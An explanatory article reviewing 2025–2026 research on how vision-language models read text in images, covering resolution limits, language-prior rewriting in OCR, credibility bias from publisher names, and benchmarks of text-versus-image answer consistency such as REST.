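# How Visual Presentation Changes What AI Models Read and Trust

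## How a model reads text in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. People use VLMs to extract numbers from scanned invoices, answer questions about slides and contracts, and read web pages from screenshots. In these cases the model receives the words as part of an image, and the image's appearance (its font, size, layout, logo and photographs) can change what the model transcribes, how it uses the words, and whether it treats them as true.

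Rendering text means turning it into an image with a given font, size, colour, resolution and layout. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) rendered short articles about subjects such as a reservoir, a telescope and vaccine storage as images of 1,024 by 768 pixels, many with a publisher's name across the top. They asked a VLM whether each image was a credible, trustworthy news source, yes or no. The model processes an image in several steps before it answers, and information can be lost at each one.

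### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers, and an image has to be converted to the same form. The software first cuts the image into a grid of small square patches; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical size. A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and mixes in information from the other patches, so the numbers for part of one letter in a headline also reflect the rest of the headline. These lists are called visual tokens. A small connecting network, the projector, then converts them to the format the language model uses for words. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, calls this combination of encoder, projector and language model the "standard recipe".

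*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) examines the encoder of Qwen3.8, a recent family of open models. The encoder splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and, at the end, merges each block of two by two patches into one token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. The news screenshot would give 3,072 patches and then 768 visual tokens. Claude models use squares of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, so the same screenshot would give 1,036 tokens.

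The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and predicts its answer from all of them, without needing a transcript of the characters in the image. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, looked for such a transcript inside Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes its input in 36 successive layers. The answer drew on the image between layers 14 and 30, but the printed words became recognisable as words only from layer 24 onward. Shi estimates that 81% of what the answer took from the image came before the words became recognisable.

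### How small the print can be

Every visual token takes computing time and costs money, so models and services limit the number. *RVLM* (2026) points out that on a fixed grid the count depends on the image's area, not its content. A blank margin uses as many tokens as the same area of dense footnotes. Some models use the same number of tokens for every image. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and then averages these down to 256 tokens.

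Anthropic's and OpenAI's services use more tokens for larger images, but they handle very large images differently. Recent Claude models shrink any image that has a long side above 2,576 pixels or would need more than 4,784 tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI keeps the image at full size by default and rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Consider a screenshot of a long web page, 1,280 pixels wide and 8,000 tall, with capital letters 11 pixels high. Recent Claude models would shrink it to about 412 by 2,576 pixels, which reduces the capitals to 3.5 pixels. OpenAI's default would keep the capitals at 11 pixels and use 12,000 tokens for the image. Despite its name, OpenAI's "high" detail setting would halve each side of the screenshot.

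In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured how large text must be for a model to read it. In November 2026 they showed seven models random five-character codes, printed at ten sizes on plain grey backgrounds from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, and looked for the size at which each model read half the codes exactly. On the smallest background, which has the dimensions of the news screenshot, every model reached that level with capitals of 6 pixels or less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 4.2 pixels there and 12.0 pixels on the largest background, because the service had shrunk the image first. The capitals on the long web page are only 3.5 pixels, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 would probably misread them more often than not, at least in names and numbers that it could not guess from context. The seven models were one open Qwen model and small and mid-sized models from Anthropic, Google and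 OpenAI, so the results don't cover those three companies' largest models.

The encoder also loses detail, even when the image hasn't been shrunk. When the AllSpark Team used a simple linear method to reconstruct the original pixels from Qwen3.8's visual tokens, patterns that repeated more often than about once every 42 pixels were reconstructed poorly. In one photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, the model counted three, but it counted four after the photograph was enlarged fourfold. The model can still read letters smaller than 42 pixels, since Qwen3.8 read capitals of 5.4 pixels in the eye exam. The encoder probably preserves which letter is there but loses much of its exact appearance.

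The amount of text each visual token represents also limits how accurately a model can read. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, measured this with a model built for transcription, or optical character recognition (OCR). The model copied about 97% of a page's text correctly when that text would have filled fewer than ten text tokens for every visual token. At twenty to one, accuracy fell to about 60%.

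How a model divides an image can affect its answer. Some VLMs cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately, and the number of tiles depends on the image's exact dimensions. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the height of one image by a single pixel. MiniCPM-V-4.5 then used two tiles instead of four, and its answer changed from the correct "24" to "1". Across seven open models, one-pixel changes switched answers between right and wrong more often when they altered the tiling or token grid than when they did not, by 5.6 percentage points on average. In 59.3% of 300 such errors, the model could still write out the relevant text when the researchers told it what to read, so illegibility was often not the cause.

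### Three routes to the same page

A model can receive a page as text or as an image. A browsing tool can pass it the page's underlying text or its HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. A separate transcription step can turn a screenshot or scan into plain text before the model reads it. The model can also take the pixels directly.

| Route | What reaches the model | What usually drops out |
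|---|---|---|
| Underlying text or HTML | Exact characters; in HTML, also link addresses and hidden text | Visual layout, logos, photographs, words inside pictures |
| Separate transcription | Visible words, including any copying errors | Logos, photographs, colour, much of the layout, hidden text |
| Pixels read directly | Layout, logos, colour, photographs, and words that are large enough | Hidden text, link addresses, file metadata |

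Hidden text is text in a page's code that a human visitor does not see, such as white letters on a white background. A model that works from the HTML may take it in along with the article. A model that works from a screenshot generally sees what the visitor sees, including the masthead and the photographs. But Anthropic and OpenAI state that their models do not process image metadata, so a record of origin attached to a photograph would not reach the model.

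Transcribing a page can help or hurt, depending on the scan's resolution and the type of question. Shi had Qwen3-VL-8B reread selected pages of long documents, either as images or as its own transcript. For questions that depended on text, the transcript did better than the images by 6.9 points on coarse scans (48 dots per inch) but worse by 1.7 points on sharp ones (144 dots per inch). For questions about purely pictorial evidence, transcribing lowered accuracy by 8.3 points. Transcription errors also persist when a language model receives only the text, because it has no image to check a doubtful digit against.

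Products often mix the routes. When a developer sends a PDF to Claude, the system converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text beside it, according to Anthropic's *PDF support* page. Anthropic says that in the Claude app, Claude analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Adding one page to a 100-page report may therefore stop Claude from analysing its charts and logos, without any notice in the answer.

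### Reading, reasoning and believing

A model can answer a question about a page incorrectly because it misreads the characters, reasons badly about them, or misjudges what to believe. These failures have different remedies. A sharper image helps with misreading but may do nothing for the other two. Here, "read", "reason" and "believe" describe only what a model outputs.

A reading failure occurs when the detail never reaches the model. In the eye exam, no model read a single code correctly once the text had shrunk to less than half its readable size, and the models rarely claimed that they had. They were less reliable about admitting what they couldn't see when Vohra and Xu asked multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a confident wrong answer to 43% of the questions it got right from enlarged tiles but wrong from the whole photograph. For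 Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 5%. The models may have guessed more here than with the codes because a multiple-choice question always offers a wrong answer to choose.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example for reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of grade-school arithmetic problems when they were given as text, but only 30.7% when they were given as images. The model could read the images well enough, since it got 94.8% right when it had to write out each image first and then solve the problem from its own transcript. Its answers averaged 617 characters from text, including the working, but only 32 from images, usually little more than a number. The difference between a model's results on text and on images of the same text is its modality gap, which varies a great deal. GPT-5.2 did as well from images as from text on these problems. On a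 different task, questions about short passages, Shi found in October 2026 that GPT-6.1 scored 3.6 points lower from the image than from its own transcript, while Gemini 4 did no worse.

The news screenshots may show the third kind of failure. Liao and Cao wrote each article in two versions with the same facts. One version attributed its claims to named people and public records, while the other used phrases like "sources say" and a sensational tone. They first asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures. Its answers depended on the version and hardly at all on the publisher's name, so the model could evidently read the evidence. They then asked whether the article was credible. With a name such as Reuters at the top, the badly sourced version scored +1.58 on average, which leans towards "yes". With a tabloid's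 name, the well-sourced version scored −1.00, which leans towards "no". The model appears to have a credibility prior, a learned expectation of how trustworthy a publisher is.

Those scores are log-odds. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw score for every word it might write, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If one subtracts the raw score for "No" from the raw score for "Yes", the result is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

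log-odds = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

At zero, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of +1.58 gives about 4.85, so "yes" is about 4.85 times as likely as "no", and its share of the two is 4.85 ÷ 5.85, or about 83%. For −1.00, the ratio is about 0.37, and the share of "yes" is 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or about 27%. These shares exclude any other words the model might have written.

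Log-odds are useful because percentages change little when a model is nearly certain. Adding one unit moves a model from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. Log-odds also show changes that a user would never notice, because a product that always prints the likelier word prints "Yes" at both +0.1 and +6. Liao and Cao caution that the size of their scores depends on how they phrase the question, though the direction and the ranking of publishers stay the same.

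A larger doubt is that Liao and Cao asked about the "news source" rather than the story. A careful person might call Reuters a credible source while distrusting one thinly sourced article under its name, so a "yes" to their question is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than a "yes" to whether the story is true. They also didn't test any frontier models; their seven models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters.

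## Copying what is printed and guessing what is likely

A model that misreads a page may still produce good English. Given the misprint "prbolem", it may write "problem". A faithful transcription reproduces the characters on the page, including mistakes, and marks anything illegible. A plausible reconstruction gives the most likely wording. On a clean page of ordinary prose the two are identical, so a test on such pages can't show which one a model produces.

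The tendency to reconstruct comes from the language prior, the model's expectation of which words are likely before it looks at the page. In a simplified picture, the choice between two readings depends on two terms, which add up as log-odds:

log-odds of "problem" over "prbolem" = evidence from the image + language prior

Suppose the shapes on a slightly blurred page fit "prbolem" 1,000 times better than "problem", but "problem" is 100,000 times more likely in that sentence. In natural logs, the evidence for "problem" is −6.9 from the shapes plus 11.5 from the sentence. The total is 4.6, which makes "problem" 100 times more likely than "prbolem". If the page were sharper and the shapes fit "prbolem" ten million times better, the misprint would be 100 times more likely instead. These numbers are invented, and a VLM doesn't calculate the two terms separately, but the example shows why the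 prior matters more when a page is blurred, and why a strong enough prior can outweigh even perfectly legible letters.

These errors are hard to notice because the model's prior favours words that fit the sentence. Traditional OCR programs such as Tesseract work mainly from the shapes of the characters, so their errors tend to be strings like "prob1em", which a spellchecker will catch. A wrong word that makes sense usually goes unnoticed until someone compares the transcript with the original.

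Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUDISTILL*, strengthened the language prior of a very small VLM (460 million parameters) by training it partly to imitate the text-only language model inside it. Compared with a copy trained on the same data without that teacher, it recognized plain text about equally well but was much worse at extracting fields from documents such as receipts and forms. It turned the string PEAEC into "peace", rounded numbers and shortened names. It also sometimes copied a valid entry from the wrong field, which is a different fault. The team trained each version only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

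### DeepSeek-OCR without help from language

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much DeepSeek-OCR, the transcription model from the previous section, depends on its language prior. They rendered the text of 112 English pages in less and less predictable versions. In one, they replaced important words with absurd ones, so that "issues of the Speaker" became "whispers of the Squeaker". In others, they swapped two letters, or shuffled all the letters, in 5% or 10% of the words. Finally, they replaced every word with a random string of upper- and lower-case letters.

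The table shows the model's average precision, roughly the share of its output that was correct. The three modes differ in image resolution and number of visual tokens per page.

| Mode | Visual tokens | Ordinary text | Absurd words | 10% of words shuffled | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 64 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 19.8% |
| Small | 100 | 95.2% | 91.6% | 86.6% | 42.1% |
| Base | 256 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 61.7% |

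The paper's headline result, a fall from about 90% to 20% without linguistic support, applies only to Tiny mode. The model depended less on predictable text when it had more visual tokens, and absurd words hardly affected its performance in Base mode. Its mistakes show it guessing likely words instead of copying the printed text. It read "ayreadl" as "already", "eepetadr" (a shuffled "repeated") as "expected", and "Squeaker" as "Square".

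Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". That goes too far, because random text is also harder to read for other reasons. A random letter in mixed case carries about 5.7 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 52), several times as much as a letter of English prose, so the same 64 tokens have to hold far more information. Tiny mode also shrinks the page to 512 by 512 pixels, which makes "s" and "S" easy to confuse.

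The critique doesn't contradict DeepSeek's own figures. Wei and colleagues measured their 97% on ordinary English pages from the same benchmark, and Liang and colleagues got similar scores on ordinary text. But that figure depends on the text being partly predictable, and it probably wouldn't hold for a page of part numbers or surnames. Wei and colleagues also propose storing the older parts of a long conversation as shrunken images, and for the same reason, a model reading those images might recover the gist but not a phone number.

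Models can misread dense pages even when the text is ordinary. In Wei and colleagues' own tests, transcripts of newspapers in Tiny mode had an edit distance of 0.94, on a scale where 0 is a perfect copy. A mode that adds close-up tiles of the page reduced this to 0.12. Liang and colleagues put more and more of a story into one image, and the errors began with a name. At 2,500 text tokens, the Base-mode transcript was almost perfect, except that "Xingfu" had become "Yingxiu". At 3,000 tokens, the model invented the first half of a sentence, and at 8,000 it wrote that the text was a placeholder for an image.

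Liang and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-OCR with 11 other models. (They count 13 baselines, but two are DeepSeek-OCR in different modes.) PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system with only 70 million parameters, fell from 94.4% on ordinary text to 89.5% on random letters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, about a thousand times larger, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. Liang and colleagues present this as a contrast between traditional systems and models that go straight from image to text, but they have little evidence for the traditional side. The only other traditional system, MinerU, scored 9% even on ordinary text, so its result is no evidence about priors. And MonkeyOCR-3B, which they group with the image-to-text models, still scored 80% on random letters.

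### Newer models differ widely

In July 2026, Lee, Ak and colleagues ran a broader test in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* They altered about 5% of the characters on legible pages in English, Chinese and Korean and gave the pages to 15 systems. On English pages with shuffled letters, the share of wrong words rose by 6.9 percentage points for InternVL3.5-4B, 1.9 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.2 for Tesseract and only 0.1 for Gemini 3 Flash.

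The researchers then sorted the errors on the shuffled words. The share that restored the original word was 58.6% for olmOCR-2, a VLM specialised in transcription, 27.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, and zero for both Gemini 3 Flash and the traditional programs. These results only partly fit Lee and colleagues' argument that models with stronger language priors rewrite more. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, presumably has a strong prior but restored no words, while olmOCR-2 had the highest rate despite extra training in copying documents. Rewriting therefore isn't inevitable in a VLM. However, Gemini's score leaves out 44 of the 500 English pages, because it failed to process them in at least one version.

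Qwen3-VL-4B also made more errors on unaltered words when other words on the page were altered, up to 7.3 times as many as on a clean page. It rewrote up to 10% of altered words with four to six letters, but none of the long ones. Shuffling the inside of a short word moves few letters, which may be why the model more often reads it as the original.

*PP-OCRv6 (2026)*, a report on a rival OCR system, gives examples of GPT-5.5 and three other large VLMs correcting deliberate misspellings. The system's developers chose these examples, which show that larger models can do this but not how often they do. The commercial models in Lee and colleagues' test were small or mid-sized, and the largest models of late 2026 have not been tested on it.

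### Greek editions and a police archive

Old documents are hard to transcribe because their spelling is unfamiliar and readers often want it preserved. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open VLMs, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against two traditional text-recognition programs on printed editions of ancient Greek and Arabic. On newly rendered Greek pages, they scrambled the letters across the words of each sentence. Error rates rose by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the VLMs, compared with 2.8 and 6.1 for the traditional programs. Scrambling only the word order added at most 0.6 points. The VLMs seem to rely much more on how words are spelled than on word order.

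When the VLMs misread a Greek word on real scans, they produced another genuine Greek word 27% of the time. Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar editions, did so 17% of the time. These wrong words can enter a digital edition or a search index, and a scholar may later cite them as the ancient author's own.

A fluent error doesn't prove that the model ignored the page, however. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much each token of the output depended on the image:

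image gain = log(probability with the image) − log(probability without it)

When olmOCR-2 substituted one Greek word for another, the image had made the token it produced only about 1.2 times as likely (a median gain of 0.17). For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image had made it about 7 times as likely (a gain of 1.97). Qwen was apparently using the image and still getting the word wrong, so its substitutions may come more from misreading than from guessing.

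In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) examined 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, which historians and human rights investigators use to establish what happened to people. The researchers told the models to preserve the original spelling, invent nothing and write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read the text. Qwen 3.6 nevertheless corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left the misspelled "permamentes" unchanged. On a patch with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model. Some models added names to clearly legible lists, or replaced one person or country with another.

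Gardella and colleagues present these as examples and don't count how often they occur. For privacy, they used only models that could run on their own computers, so the results don't cover the leading commercial services.

### What the character error rate hides

By the usual measure, the VLMs did very well on the Uruguayan pages. The character error rate (CER) counts the changes needed to turn the transcript into the correct text:

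CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of characters in the correct text

The best model, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, had a median CER of 1.7%, against 11.9% for Tesseract. But CER gives every character the same weight. In an invented police report of 2,000 characters, one sentence reads, "Carlos Díaz informed on Marcos Díaz." Swapping the two first names turns the informer into the victim, but it takes only four substitutions, for a CER of 0.2%. Suppose the report also says that Marcos was in prison until 1976, and a witness accuses him of a robbery in 1975. If the model writes 1974 instead of 1976, he loses his alibi, and the CER is 0.05%. A transcript with 34 slips like "tbe" for "the" has a CER of 1.7% and can still have every fact right.

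Averages also hide other differences. On the Greek scans, Kraken and a VLM called LightOnOCR had the same median CER, 4.1%, but Kraken copied 53% of the lines without any error and LightOnOCR only 27%. An editor would therefore have far more lines to correct in LightOnOCR's transcript. On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen 3.6's mean CER was 11.2%, much higher than its median, because it failed badly on a few pages. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking the names, dates and identifiers in a test document and scoring them separately. This would reveal errors like the swapped names in the police report, which barely affect CER.

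### Writing something when the text is unreadable

Models that can't read a text often answer in the wrong script instead of returning nothing or admitting they can't read it. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 158 writing systems, most of them rare in training data. Averaged over the scripts, the models answered in the right script 12.5% of the time and in a wrong one 68.4% of the time. Gujarati might come out as Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and Coptic as Greek. The models returned nothing 6.0% of the time, and the rest was junk such as repeated digits. One model, dots.ocr, returned nothing 42.1% of the time.

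These averages give a rare historical script the same weight as the Latin alphabet, on which every model did reasonably well. The prompt also asked for the text without commentary, which may have made the models less likely to flag text they couldn't read. The two commercial models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and neither was a frontier model in late 2026.

This also happens in familiar scripts, where GPT-4.1 tended to replace rare Chinese characters with common ones. When the researchers told it the language, the script and exactly which characters were in the image, the share of Chinese-character sentences it copied almost perfectly rose by more than 20 percentage points. The hint made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts in that experiment.

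*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) gave models an explicit way to leave text out. Each of its 300 images contained two messages in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. People read the shaded message correctly 96% of the time. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined message but got the shaded one right in at most 1% of images. This held even when the prompt explained both layers.

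Some of the answers were language-prior errors, though the failure to see the shading was not. The prompt included instructions not to guess and to return one message if the model could read only one. Claude Sonnet 5 almost always returned one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned two for nearly every image, although the second was almost never right. Models sometimes read a few letters of the shaded message correctly and filled in the rest with likely ones.

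Shrinking the images from 512 to 64 pixels a side reversed the result. The outlines disappeared, and the models read the shaded message in 94% to 100% of images. A service that resizes an image before the model receives it could therefore change which message the model reads. Stamps and watermarks over ordinary print might pose a similar problem, though the experiment used only one artificial font.

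### When correcting a misprint becomes falsification

Some corrections are useful. Someone searching thousands of scanned letters for "abejas" will want to find the page that has "avejas". If a scratch has removed half of one letter in "problem", restoring the letter reproduces what was printed. Gardella and colleagues count plausible text as hallucinated if it is unsupported or contradicted by the image. By that standard, the remaining half of the letter may justify restoring it, but a hole in the page doesn't justify guessing the missing surname.

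In other documents the misspelling is the important part. If a fraudulent email gives its address as "paypa1.com", with the digit 1 in place of the final "l" in "paypal", a transcript that reads "paypal.com" removes the evidence of fraud. If a misspelled word in a doctor's note could be either of two drugs, correcting it means choosing a treatment. Even a correction that is probably right can do harm in these cases, because the reader doesn't know there was anything to check.

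Human editors also correct misprints, but careful ones mark the change with brackets or a note. A silent change becomes falsification when someone relies on the transcript as a record of what was printed. Telling a model to copy exactly may not prevent silent changes, as the Uruguayan test showed. The models also correct misprints inconsistently, which can mislead readers. A historian who finds "permamentes" intact may reasonably assume that the model left the other spellings alone too.

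Correcting the transcript in a separate step keeps the literal version available, but the corrections still need checking. Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B revise finished transcripts without access to the page. The revisions significantly improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek but worsened the output of six in Arabic.

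## The same words as text and as an image

A model should give the same answer about the same content in any form. If a lease sets a notice period of 60 days, the model should report 60 days whether it receives the lease as text, a scan or a screenshot. Even a model that transcribes an image of a page perfectly may answer questions about it differently than if it had received the same words as text.

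Researchers give a model the same questions as text and as images, then either measure the difference between its overall scores, called the modality gap, or check whether it gives the same answer to each question in both formats. A model can have no gap and still be inconsistent, for example if it gets ten questions right only as text and ten others right only as images.

### When formatting is part of the content

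The principle applies only if both versions contain the same information, and the same words don't guarantee that. Suppose a contract says "Payment is due within 30 14 days", with a line through "30". Someone looking at the page sees a deadline of 14 days. If a converter drops the line, the text has two numbers and doesn't show which one applies. Tables can lose information too, because the position of a value is part of its meaning. If a dosage table has columns for adults, children and infants, and the middle cell is empty, the row becomes "20 mg 5 mg" as plain text, and the smaller dose could be for children or for infants. Italics can also change what a sentence implies. "*She* didn't take the money" suggests that someone else did, while "She didn't *take* the money" suggests that she got it some other way.

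In these cases a model can reasonably answer differently when it gets only the plain text, because the conversion has removed information. Some tools try to prevent this. *TexTAR* (2025), for example, recognises bold, italic, underlined and struck-out words in images of documents, so that software can keep this formatting when it converts a page.

*What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, October 2026) tested the effect of losing formatting, using 76 real policy documents in Word format. In each document, the author had highlighted some requirements or put them in red, and left at least three others unmarked. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list every requirement the author had singled out. They scored the lists with F1, which is 1 only if a list contains all the marked requirements and nothing else. The model scored 0.690 when the text included labels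 for the formatting and its likely meaning. It scored 0.150 with text from Docling, a common converter that drops colour and highlighting, and 0.075 with plain text. Six models, including GPT-5.6, showed a similar loss.

With Docling's text, Claude wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, about four times as many as with the labelled text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model guesses when it can't see the formatting. Their plain-text results don't fit this conclusion well, since the model listed only 0.5% of the unmarked requirements and mostly just missed the marked ones.

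When they also removed one kind of label at a time, F1 fell by 0.302 without highlighting and by 0.262 without colour, but hardly changed without bold, italics or strikethrough. The correct answers were, by definition, the requirements in red or with highlighting, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of anything else, and the result doesn't show that strikethrough is unimportant. A question like "How many days does the buyer have to pay?" would test strikethrough more fairly.

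### Measuring consistency with REST

Testing the principle requires questions whose formatting carries no meaning. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, December 2025) introduced such a benchmark, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests). The paper tested 15 models on each question in three forms: as text, as an image, and split between the two.

The questions came from four sets. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ARC covers school science, and GSM-Symbolic consists of arithmetic word problems. The researchers generated the fourth set, 150 equation puzzles called SOEBench, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. They left out questions of more than 800 characters and rendered the rest in sharp black type on white. Each model also had to transcribe every image, and the main results count only the questions whose letters and digits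 it copied perfectly. When solving the questions, the models were prompted to reason step by step.

The Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) measures how often a model gives one answer in all three forms:

RER = questions with the same answer in all three forms ÷ all questions

The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) looks only at questions the model can solve in some form:

CFR = questions answered correctly in one or two forms but not all three ÷ questions answered correctly in at least one form

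Suppose a model answers ten questions in each of three forms. It gets six right in every form and gives the same wrong answer to a seventh every time. It gets two right as text but wrong as images, and gives three different wrong answers to the last. Seven questions, including the one with the repeated wrong answer, have the same answer in all three forms, so the RER is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. The CFR counts only the eight questions the model got right in at least one form. It got two of those wrong in another form, so the CFR is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

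The RER, averaged over the four sets, ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. The table shows six of the 15 models, with their MMLU accuracy for comparison.

| Model | RER | CFR | MMLU as text | MMLU as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
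| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 47.0% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 29.5% | 25.3% |

The lowest scores reflect the models' general ability more than their handling of images. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right and give the same answer three times in a row on only one question in 16. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny performed close to random guessing in every form of the test.

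The more capable models give better evidence of inconsistency. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did equally well on MMLU from text and from images, yet it gave the same answer in all three forms for only 83.3% of the questions. The form changed its answer on about one question in six, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Where accuracy differed between forms, it was usually higher with text. The largest gap for a commercial model was in arithmetic, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 79.4% with text and 50.5% with images.

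Some changes in the answers may be random. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, but GPT-5-mini doesn't offer that setting. The commercial models were also small, and the researchers ran three of them with extended reasoning off or at its minimum.

A harder version, REST+, uses 1,085 MMLU questions, each as text and in ten different images. Nine images combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured type. The best RER was 72.1%, for InternVL3-14B, and GPT-5-mini fell to 67.6%. Part of the large drop from the REST scores occurs because up to eleven answers have to agree instead of three. If each image had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, 94% of questions would keep the same answer across two images, but only 74% would across ten.

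### How the prompt changes the gap

Sun and colleagues, whose arithmetic results appeared in the first section, tried to find out why images lower accuracy. In March 2026 they tested seven models on seven benchmarks, and they presented the questions in up to five ways:

- as text;
- as an image that contains both the question and the instructions;
- as an image of the question, with the instructions as text;
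- as an image that the model has to transcribe and then solve in the same response;
- as an image that the model only transcribes, after which it receives its own transcript as a new text question.

The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Text | Image | Image, instructions as text | Transcribe and solve in one response | Transcribe, then solve separately |
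|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 75.9% | 55.1% |

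Trouble reading images can't explain several of these scores. Pixtral-12B got 3.8% right from ordinary text, but 75.9% when it had to transcribe an image first. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did well when the instructions were inside the image, but almost always failed when they came as text beside it.

The likely cause is the prompt, which told the models to "enclose only the final answer" in a pair of tags. The researchers meant that nothing else should go inside the tags, but a model could read this as a request to leave out the working altogether. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5% here from text, but 84.4% on similar problems in REST, where the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

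Sun and colleagues checked this by adding the sentence "Please think step-by-step" to the images. Pixtral-12B rose from 8.1% to 73.2%, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 30.7% to 87.0%. So the gap of 63 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, the most striking result in the paper, shrinks to about 7 points if someone adds one sentence to the image. (The text score in that comparison is still the one without the extra sentence.)

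Developers often try to avoid the gap by telling a model to transcribe the page before it answers. In the table, this works very well in some cases and very badly in others. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better when it transcribed and answered in separate steps than when it did both in one response. GPT-5.2 needed no help with images and lost 28 points when it worked from its own transcripts. Misreading can't explain a loss that large, because the model had just solved the same problems from the images. A problem with the prompts or the answer format seems more likely.

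Van Sprang and colleagues also found mixed results when they told models to transcribe first. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 9.1 points on arithmetic but remained 20 points below its text score. A small DeepSeek model lost 13.1 points on MMLU, and GPT-5-mini gained about one point on each of the four sets. Developers would have to test the method on their own model and task.

### Training a model on its own working

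Sun and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation, in which a model learns to do with images what it already does with text. They had Qwen3-VL-8B solve about 7,000 GSM8K training problems as text and kept the full solutions that reached the right answer. Then they showed the model images of the same problems and trained it to write those solutions. They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained only a small set of extra weights in the language model. The training took about two hours on a single processor.

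Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 92.7% on images of the test problems and stayed about the same on text, at 94.1%. The model seems to have learned to write out its working when the problem comes as an image. It probably didn't learn much new arithmetic, because the training worked almost as well when the researchers also kept solutions with wrong answers.

The same training on arithmetic also helped with other questions, raising InternVL3-8B's score on MMLU images from 33.9% to 68.0%. But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU instead, its gap on that benchmark fell from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because its text score dropped from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its image score barely moved, from 71.0% to 71.7%.

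The researchers tried the method on two open models with about 8 billion parameters and trained each version once. People who use a commercial model and can't retrain it can instead ask it to show its working, which gave Qwen3-VL-8B most of the same gain.

### Misreading or missing working

Misreading explains only a small part of these gaps when the print is sharp. In REST, excluding the questions that a model had transcribed incorrectly hardly changed the results. GPT-5-mini's RER was 90.7% with or without them. Sun and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of wrong words in a transcript and the accuracy of answers based on it (a correlation of 0.16).

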